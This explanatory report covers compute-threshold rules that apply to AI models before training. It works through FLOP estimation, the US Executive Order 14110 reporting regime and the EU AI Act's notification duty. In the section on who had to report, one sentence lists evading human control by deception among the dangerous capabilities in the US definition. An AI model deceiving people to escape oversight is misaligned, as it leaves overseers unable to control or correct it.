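# Compute thresholds that trigger AI rules before a model is trained

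## How can a rule apply to a model that does not exist yet?

Some rules on artificial intelligence apply before a model exists because they use a planned-compute trigger, which takes effect when a developer plans or starts a training run that it expects to exceed a stated number of arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the government or take certain precautions, regardless of what the finished model can do. The United States adopted a prominent early example in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which set a general threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold of 10^25. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a 10^26 threshold, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The narrower SB 53 became law there in 2025.

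A rule can apply to a model before it exists if it is based on the amount of computation planned for training. A developer can estimate this amount in advance because it has to secure the machines before it can start. Regulators would prefer to act on what a model can do, but they cannot test that before training. Testing at the end of training may be too late, because thieves could already have copied the model or the developer's own staff could have put it to work. How useful such a rule is depends on how accurately developers can estimate the number of operations and how much regulators can infer about the model from it.

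### What the number counts

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words) and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. Each adjustment takes a lot of arithmetic on specialised chips. Multiplying or adding two decimal numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOPs used in training is the model's training compute.

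FLOP measures total work done and is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that speed, one chip would need about a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold.

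Most of the computation used to develop a model happens during pre-training, the first run, which builds the model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey whose writing team included more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to make it follow instructions or reason better. Once people use the finished model, every answer takes further computation, called inference compute. Systems that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer use more of it.

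*EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model, breaks down the model's training compute by stage for the AI Act. Pre-training took 5.5 × 10^22 of the total 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and post-training took 3.6 × 10^20, well under 1%. Capability gains do not follow those proportions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used (inference). Yet *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing threshold regimes, finds that they all base their duties on training compute and none on inference.

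### Two ways to estimate a run in advance

The first method needs only the design of the model. For a standard language model,

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the mechanics of training. When the model makes a prediction, it performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

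Meta's Llama 3 405B is a convenient case because the company published the inputs. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same total. The formula also nearly matches a published figure for an older model, OpenAI's GPT-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, and the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23. This match is weak evidence that the formula is accurate, because whoever compiled the list probably used the same formula.

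A developer can know P and D before it trains a model, as Meta did. Meta started from a total compute budget, which is the quantity a threshold rule requires. It then trained a series of small models of between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated from them to find the best size for that budget. The result was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on figures close to these.

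The second method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Utilisation falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. Take 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 × 10^12 operations a second, at 40% utilisation. Together they perform about 6.3 × 10^18 operations a second, and to reach 3.8 × 10^25 they need some six million seconds, or about 70 days.

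Meta reported similar inputs, with up to 16,384 H100s each performing about 400 trillion operations a second, or 41% of peak. It also counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch, but the machines still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so stoppages might add a week to the 70 days.

Both formulas appear in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission will enforce the AI Act but do not bind developers. The annex offers the first formula only for some dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so a calculation based on the total parameter count would overstate their compute. The annex uses the same 989 trillion operations a second for an H100 in the second formula, but its worked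 example assumes 50% utilisation. On that assumption, the Llama run would take 56 days. A developer that booked 16,000 chips for 70 days for such a run and expected 50% utilisation would report 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP but use 3.8 × 10^25.

The Commission allows an error of that size, accepting any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This tolerance is small compared with the gap between the EU and US thresholds. The US threshold is ten times the EU one, and a 30% error in either direction leaves Llama 3 405B well above the EU threshold and well below the US one. Only a developer close to a threshold has reason to worry about the precision of its estimate. Deciding what to include in the total is harder than calculating it, and the EU has its own rules on what counts.

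### Why more computation has tended to mean more capability

A count of operations would be useless to a regulator if it had no bearing on what a model can do. The main evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. They concern a quantity called loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. As training compute grows, loss falls along a smooth curve, roughly

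L(C) ≈ L₀ + a × C^(−b),

with L₀, a and b fitted to past runs. Every tenfold increase in compute removes the same proportion of the loss that remains above the floor L₀. The returns diminish, but over the range that researchers have tested they have kept coming, because extra compute pays for more parameters and more data together.

Lawmakers care about a model's useful or dangerous abilities, though, and these follow from loss much less regularly than loss follows from compute. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes the laws for pre-training as well established but finds little agreement on how to forecast performance on actual tasks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports instead that benchmark accuracy scales predictably with training FLOP. Meta's experience supports this second view, at least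 for one test. Before pre-training began, the Llama team forecast its largest model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, from experiments that used less than a three-thousandth of the compute, and the forecast was only slightly low. But this was one developer extrapolating mostly from its own models on a familiar kind of question. Other abilities are undetectable in small models and appear only at a larger scale, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this makes them hard to predict. A regulator therefore can't be sure that a dangerous ability, such as helping with a biological weapon, will increase smoothly with compute.

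Across developers, the link between compute and capability is only statistical. The best measurement comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which analysed 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 using MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times more compute was associated with about 2.2 times better odds of a correct answer, so a model scoring 50% would rise to about 69%. But compute accounted for only 32% of the variation in scores across the sample. The rest came from the developer, the date and the peculiarities of each model. Even within the same company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th, which is a bigger gap than the one between the EU and US thresholds.

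At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. Threshold rules target frontier models, so this figure matters more for them than the 32%. But the estimate rests on only two models, the top scorers in the first and last periods of the data. It also reflects how much the largest training runs grew. Compute rose almost 5,000-fold between those two models, an increase whose effect differences in technique were unlikely to match. If compute grew more slowly, it would probably account for a smaller share of performance.

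A regulator may be better served by an estimate of the best scores models can reach with a given amount of compute than by an estimate of the average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models, most of them open for anyone to download and modify, to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pre-training compute. This ceiling followed compute far more regularly than individual scores did. Base models straight out of pre-training sometimes did worse than smaller ones, but the best results after post-training rose steadily with compute. On four of six tests, a ceiling fitted to one period's models held within two percentage points for the next period's. In mathematics, the clear exception, the ceiling at a given amount of compute kept rising.

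Compute helps estimate what someone could get out of a model, which is arguably more useful for a precautionary rule than knowing what a particular developer will get, something compute predicts poorly. However, the best performance possible with a given amount of compute has shifted in mathematics, which is a warning about fixed thresholds. Better algorithms lower the compute that a given capability requires, but a threshold written into a statute stays the same until someone changes it.

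### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest case for basing regulation on training compute, though they concede that it is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself, so a small model may be more dangerous than a large one.

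Proponents of compute thresholds argue that regulators need some way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and that compute works better for this than the alternatives. It is a single number that a developer can easily calculate before training. Evading a threshold by using less compute means sacrificing capability, because with a given method a smaller run produces a weaker model. Capability tests track the actual danger more closely, but they require a trained model. So does effective compute, which adjusts the raw count for how good current methods are, because the adjustment depends on measured performance.

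Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a compute threshold tends to exempt small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final run. These figures assume that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. At the same price and the 40% utilisation in the Llama example, 10^25 FLOP would cost nearly $13 million. Either estimate for 10^25 FLOP is more than most academic groups can afford but trivial for a leading laboratory. A fixed threshold exempts fewer developers over time, since the computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

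Because compute is a crude measure, they would limit what the threshold is used for. Crossing it should bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige the developer to study its risks. It can also trigger a few precautions, but tests of the finished model should determine which safeguards the model ultimately needs. Other fields of law work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks, without presuming that every one of them does harm.

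*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds a "clear lack of consensus" in the literature on compute thresholds. Some writers support them if regulators design them well, others would accept them only in combination with measures closer to risk, and the computer scientist Sara Hooker would avoid them because she considers them poor proxies for risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong and warns against tying rules to one use of computing power.

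These objections are strongest against compute as a measure of danger, a use that Heim and Koessler hardly defend, and weaker against the argument from timing. A rule that takes effect before training has to use a quantity that exists by then, and the obvious alternatives to compute describe the company, such as its revenue or research spending. Those are workable, and regulators do use them, but they cannot distinguish a company's largest training run from a small one.

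Another weakness is that regulators still rely on developers to report their own compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). None of the jurisdictions the paper examined has an independent technical means of confirming a total or discovering a training run that a developer kept quiet about. Heim and Koessler count it in favour of compute that outsiders, above all the cloud companies that rent out chips, could check a developer's figures without seeing its secrets.

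### Which event starts the clock, and what the developer then owes

"Before training" can mean any of several moments. The table shows when each one falls in the Llama example, where day 0 is the start of the pre-training run and the threshold is the EU's 10^25.

| Event | What exists at that point | Day | What a rule can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A budget, a design, a claim on the chips | Before 0 | Notice of the estimate, a security plan, an application for permission |
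| Start of the run | An almost random model | 0 | Security already in place |
| Crossing the threshold | A partly trained model | About 18 | Notice of a measured figure, early tests |
| Release | A finished model, after post-training | After 70 | Full evaluation, documentation |

Triggering a rule at an earlier event gives more time but less certainty. Plans can change, so a rule that relies on them will produce some notices about runs that never happen. Crossing the threshold is a matter of fact, but in this example a quarter of the run is over by then. The same machines would take about 183 days to reach 10^26 operations, and the Llama run would have ended long before that. The American order covered planned activities as well as ongoing ones. Under the AI Act, the duty to notify arises when a model meets the threshold or when it becomes known that it will.

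The duties vary in strictness. The lightest is notice, where the developer tells a government what it intends so that the government can prepare. Precautions are stricter, and the usual example is securing the data centre so that nobody steals the model during training. Heim and Koessler accept such measures based on compute alone, provided that the developer may relax them if the model proves harmless. Permission is the strictest duty, since the run cannot begin until an authority agrees. Neither the American order nor the AI Act requires it, but some proposals for international treaties do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of these proposals, four of which give figures. Those four would ban runs outright above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of them also set a lower threshold, a hundredth of the one for the ban, above which a run needs a licence or monitoring.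 This gap fits Heim and Koessler's principle that a stricter duty calls for a higher threshold.

Lead time is the time between when a rule is triggered and when the model can first cause the harm the rule aims to prevent. For the rule to work, lead time must be at least as long as the response time, which is how long a government or developer needs to put safeguards in place after the trigger. For misuse by the public, lead time usually ends when the model is released, but for theft it can end during training, as soon as the unfinished model is worth stealing.

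A FLOP threshold fixes neither interval, because it measures the amount of computation and not its speed. With 100,000 H100s instead of 16,000, at the same utilisation, Meta's 70-day run would take 11 days. A trigger at the start of the run would lose most of its warning time, even if the law and the model stayed the same. A trigger at the planning stage is less affected, because a developer has to arrange for 100,000 chips well before switching them on. However, its lead time depends on how firm an intention must be before the law treats it as a plan.

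## What did the United States require developers to report about planned runs?

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, called for companies to report very large training runs to the government while they were still planning them. An executive order instructs federal agencies and does not by itself bind companies, so section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require these reports. The Commerce Department first did so with a one-off survey in January 2024. It proposed a permanent rule that September but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

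### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) covers companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) repeats the order's definition of that term. A dual-use foundation model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

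Because a company can't test a planned model against that definition, section 4.2 also set numerical thresholds, to apply until the Secretary chose others. The general threshold was 10^26 operations. It counted both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid it by doing some of the training in integer arithmetic.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Section 4.2 gives no reason for the difference. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, a run of that size would cost about $70,000, so this threshold could have applied to university laboratories as well as large AI companies.

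Companies above a threshold had to report on three matters:

- their ongoing or planned training activities, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters, which are what a thief would need to copy) and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model

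A company that had only planned a run could report something about the first and very little about the others. The order's reporting duty covered planned activities, but its interim threshold described a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The sensible reading is that a company had to report once it intended a run of that size, though section 4.2 does not specify how firm the intention had to be.

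### Computing clusters

Under a separate duty, any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if no one had planned a run on it. The interim threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second. Roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach that speed.

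The Future of Life Institute calculated in its comment on the proposed rule, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), that a cluster of this size could complete a 10^26 run in 11 days and a 10^23 run in 1,000 seconds. Those times assume full speed. At the 40% utilisation of the Llama example, the 10^26 run would take about 29 days.

The two thresholds did not match well. The 16,000 chips in the Llama example reach about a sixth of the cluster threshold, yet they could perform 10^26 operations in about half a year. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, suggested lowering the cluster threshold to 10^19 operations per second, because a cluster that fast would take about a quarter of a year to perform 10^26 operations. Under the higher threshold, the government would have had to rely on developers' own notices to learn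 of any large run on a mid-sized cluster.

Section 4.2 also told the Secretary to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their service to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The interim test combined the two thresholds, covering only runs that exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. It would not have covered a foreign customer who rented a smaller cluster for longer.

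### The survey of January 2024

The Commerce Department could already demand information from companies without writing a new rule. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, gives the President this power for national defence. The President had delegated it to the Department, which had passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models.

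Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan at an event at Stanford. Companies would have to disclose models trained with a large amount of computing power and provide information on their safety testing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) later called the exercise a "pilot survey".

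There appears to be no public account of the replies. The Defense Production Act generally forbids officials to publish such information unless the President determines that withholding it would harm national defence. In its proposed rule, eight months after the survey, the Bureau estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It also wrote that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", but cited a public tracker from the research group Epoch AI rather than its own survey. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any company reported a planned run above 10^26, or whether the government learned anything the press had not already reported.

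A survey also captures plans on only one date. A company that decided on a larger run a month later would have had no regular date for reporting it. The proposed rule was meant to fix this.

### How the proposed rule would have worked

The Bureau published its proposal on September 11, 2024. It would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Universities were not exempt. The duty arose when one of them carried out an "applicable activity" or planned to do so within six months, which meant either a training run of more than 10^26 operations or the acquisition or development of a large cluster. The proposal changed some of the order's thresholds:

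| Subject | Interim threshold in the order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Clusters | 10^20 operations per second, links over 100 gigabits per second, one data centre | More than 10^20 operations per second, links over 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |

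Under a note in the rule, one multiplication plus one addition counts as two operations, as in the 6 × P × D formula. The rule's definition of training includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The threshold applies to a "training run", but the rule does not specify whether a company should add together the operations from each stage. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, complained about this vagueness and asked for a list of activities that companies need not report.

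Companies had to email the Bureau by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 each year to report any applicable activity planned for the following six months. The Bureau would then send questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the same matters as the order, but the Bureau could add others. Companies had 14 days to correct a filing the Bureau found incomplete. They had seven days to clarify an answer if asked, and could request more time to do so.

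Suppose a company decided in March to begin a run on September 1. Its notice would be due on April 15, because that notice would cover everything planned until October 15. If the Bureau sent its questions on May 1, the answers would be due on May 31, three months before the run. But the rule set no deadline for sending the questions, so a delay could have left the Bureau with much less time between the answers and the run. The company did not need approval and could start the run on schedule whatever its answers were, even before it had given them.

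After a first notice, a company with nothing new to report still had to confirm this in writing to the Bureau every quarter. After seven consecutive quarters of confirmations, it could stop until it had another applicable activity. These confirmations would have let the Bureau distinguish a company with no plans from one that had forgotten to file. But a developer that had never filed owed no confirmation, so it could stay silent without attracting notice.

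According to Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, wilful failure to answer a survey under these regulations carries at most a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial beside the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate a 10^26 run would cost. Prison is a more credible deterrent, but prosecutors would have to show that the person acted wilfully, which is difficult when the offence is failing to disclose a plan.

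### Objections to the rule

The Bureau took comments until October 11, 2024. An agency normally answers comments when it issues the final rule, but the Bureau never issued one, so the replies come mostly from its original proposal and from supporters of the rule.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, raised the most fundamental objection, which concerned legal authority. It called the rule an abuse of the Defense Production Act and urged the Bureau to withdraw it. It argued that Congress had written the Act for emergencies and that the government should not use it in peacetime for purposes with no direct link to defence production. The Bureau had tried to establish that link in its proposal, arguing that makers of military aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government had to know which companies could supply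 advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure. The Bureau also argued that the government had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models.

*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, gives the fullest defence of the rule's legality. Nothing in the Act limits section 705 to one-off studies of an industry, although agencies had mostly used it for these, including a study of artificial intelligence in 1994, and a permanent reporting system was new. Congress has also widened "national defense" to include critical infrastructure, homeland security, energy and space. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. Bullock concluded that critics could reasonably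 call the rule bad policy but would struggle to show that it was unlawful.

That seems right about the wording of section 705, which largely lets the President decide what information to require. The rule never took effect, so no court had to decide. The companies with the best standing to sue had shown little interest in it. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for changes, but neither objected in principle to mandatory reporting. Bullock still thought that Congress should ideally pass a law explicitly authorising such a system. A statute would have settled the legal argument and been harder to undo than an executive order.

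Industry groups objected more to the paperwork. The Bureau expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) divided this by 15 companies, treated the result, 333 hours, as the Bureau's maximum for each, and told the Bureau that its members considered the figure too low. But 333 is the lowest average that the Bureau's numbers allow, because the same total spread over five companies is 1,000 hours each. The Chamber wanted annual reports. CCIA would have accepted annual or half-yearly ones, with 60 days to answer questions, and Anthropic also asked for half-yearly reports. Both trade groups asked whether a company had to keep reporting an unchanged cluster that it had already reported.

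The cost argument is weak for companies of this size. Even ten times the Bureau's average would amount to the work of less than two full-time employees, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* agreed with the Bureau that compliance would cost little compared with developing such models. The Chamber's stronger objection was that the answers would take time from the engineers who run the clusters and test the models. But less frequent reporting would have defeated much of the purpose, because if reports were annual and looked only six months ahead, a company could plan a run just after one filing date and finish it before the next.

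Other commenters thought even quarterly reports were too infrequent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) proposed extra reports whenever something significant and unexpected happened, and a schedule tied to the typical length of large training runs. Under the quarterly schedule, a company could decide in late April to do the 29-day run on a threshold-size cluster, finish it in June, and not have to report it until July 15. The Future of Life Institute wanted companies to disclose unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of finding them. It also proposed a confidential channel for employees and a national registry of large collections of advanced chips, both of which would have given the Bureau some way to check what companies told it.

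Critics had a strong case on data security, a less ideological matter. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" but proposed to receive the notices by ordinary email. A file listing each leading company's training plans, cluster locations and security measures would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. CCIA asked for a secure method of submission, limits on how much the Bureau collected, and an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. The confidentiality provisions of the Defense Production Act restrict what officials may publish, but they do not protect the data from hackers. Separately, OpenAI wanted the Bureau to use the information only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available.

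Commenters also disagreed about the threshold. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation objected that compute is a poor measure of risk and recommended triggers based on performance, which would have meant giving up notice of planned runs. The Center for AI Policy accepted compute as an interim measure that should change over time. Both the order and the proposal let the Secretary revise the thresholds without going back to Congress. CCIA did not oppose the number and asked only for consistent guidance on how to calculate it.

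### What remains in late 2026

In October 2024, Bullock expected the Bureau to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. But President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, just over three months after the comment period closed. The revocation removed the instruction to the Commerce Department to collect the information, though it did not alter the Defense Production Act, on which the proposed rule mainly relied.

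The Bureau seems to have left the rule unfinished without formally withdrawing it. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. This is weak evidence, because the entry relies on a copy of the rule from November 2024, before the revocation, and so can't show whether the Bureau withdrew it later. Either way, the rule binds nobody, because it was only proposed. As far as the public record shows, the January 2024 survey was the only time the federal government compelled companies to report planned training runs under the order.

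Federal policy returned to early access with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on June 2, 2026. The order covers cybersecurity and what it calls "covered frontier models". WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* both describe the arrangement as voluntary. According to Defense One (2026), the order encourages companies to give the government access 30 days before a model's public release, down from 90 days in an earlier outline, and bars agencies from requiring licensing or preclearance.

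Under the 2026 order, officials can test a finished model if the company agrees, but that is too late to prepare for theft during the training run. The order would not obviously prevent the government from requiring companies to report planned runs, since a reporting duty would be neither a licence nor a preclearance requirement. No such federal duty appears to exist in late 2026, so a company can begin a run of 10^26 operations or more without telling the federal government.

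## When must a developer tell the EU about a model it has not trained?

A developer that intends to offer a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training will take more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins, so it can receive the notice before the model is trained. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore it since August 2, 2026. The notice contains little more than a compute figure. It is unclear whether the duty covers models that a company trains only for its own use.

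### What the Act requires

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. They must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes, without any test of the model, that it has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

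Article 52 requires a model's provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. "Provider" is the Act's term for a company that develops a model and places it on the market. The second condition makes this a planned-compute trigger.

EU lawmakers give their reasoning in recital 112, one of the explanatory passages that precede a law's articles and guide their interpretation without creating duties. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers allocate computing resources in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. But neither the recital nor Article 52 specifies when a provider "knows" this. It could be when the board approves a budget, when the company books the chips, or when the running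 total of computation approaches 10^25 operations.

The duty covers only general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training uses more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that passes this test but can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences would therefore probably fall outside the duty, however much compute its training used. The American order, by contrast, set a lower threshold for such models than for others.

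### From estimate to notice

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 turn Article 52 into a procedure:

1. Before it starts the large pre-training run, the provider estimates the total training compute the model will use, including later stages.
2. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks at most.
3. If the estimate is lower, the provider keeps track of actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. It notifies the Commission if the total passes the threshold or is going to.
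4. The notice gives the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes the method behind it, including any approximations.

Under this procedure, Meta would have reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B before training began. Under the European Commission's standard, a provider may have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold.

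The guidelines set a deadline for making the estimate but no earliest date. A company that books its chips a year ahead could arguably foresee the result then, but it may wait until shortly before the run. If it made the estimate the day before an 11-day run, like the one on 100,000 chips described earlier, it could finish training and then file on the last permitted day, though it would still have to explain how that was "without delay".

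These details are the Commission's interpretation and do not bind courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But a developer that rejects the Commission's reading risks a fine and would have to persuade the judges that its own reading is correct.

The provider needs no approval and can start training on the day it files the notice. The notice also requires less information than the American survey was meant to collect. Under the guidelines, the provider does not have to say where the run will take place, when it will start or how it will protect the weights. Officials would have to get such details by other means, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, encourages providers to cooperate informally during training.

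It is less clear when the Act's other duties begin. The European Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, and it expects risk assessment and, where appropriate, cybersecurity throughout that lifecycle. But it also says the provider's obligations begin when the model meets the condition in Article 51. In the Llama example, the running total passes 10^25 on about day 18. A developer can't tell whether the law requires a secure data centre on day 0 or only on day 18, though the model could be stolen before then.

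### What counts towards 10^25

The Act refers to "cumulative" compute, and recital 111 includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. Under the Commission's general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission lists some exceptions, which it may change as the technology develops.

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
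|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data for training, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |
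| Research experiments that help only by teaching the staff something | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model from which this one learns | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |

Suppose a developer plans to spend 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1.6 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data and 0.9 × 10^24 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pre-training alone is below the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the European Commission. Renaming the model after each stage does not reset the count, because the Commission treats everything a provider builds on the same pre-training run as one model, even after release.

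The most significant exception is for parent models. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which can transfer much of the larger model's ability for far less compute. The compute used to train the parent does not count towards the student's total, though compute used to generate private training data for the student does. If the parent took 10^26 FLOP and the student 5 × 10^24, the developer could put the student on the market without notifying the EU, even if it was nearly as capable as models above the threshold.

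Whether a very capable student model needs a notice anyway depends on how one reads Article 52. The duty applies to models with high-impact capabilities, and compute is only one way to establish that a model has them. The European Commission's *Article 52*, a web page with the article's text and a non-binding summary, describes the duty as covering models that either meet the compute threshold or have high-impact capabilities. But under the Commission's narrower reading in the guidelines, only a compute figure can trigger the duty until the Commission adopts further benchmarks. That figure is either the 10^25 threshold or a separate one for companies that modify someone else's model.

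That separate threshold is one third of the compute used for the original model. A company whose modification uses more than this becomes the provider of the modified model, and if the original posed systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission. The Commission reasons that a modification this large will probably change the model's risks in ways the original developer could not foresee. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

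The rule has an odd result for very large models. A third of Llama 3 405B's compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without having to notify, but would have to notify if it used the same amount to train a new model. A modifier that did not know Llama's total would face a limit only about a quarter as high. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third figure. Post-training took less than 1% of EngGPT2's total compute, so a company that gave someone else's model a similar amount of extra training would not have to notify.

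### Contesting the classification of a planned model

A provider may try to rebut the presumption in Article 51 by submitting arguments with its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The usual argument would be that the model won't match the most advanced ones. Because the model may not exist yet, the European Commission accepts forecast benchmark scores, for example from scaling analyses, as well as measured ones. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, size, training data and expected use of tools.

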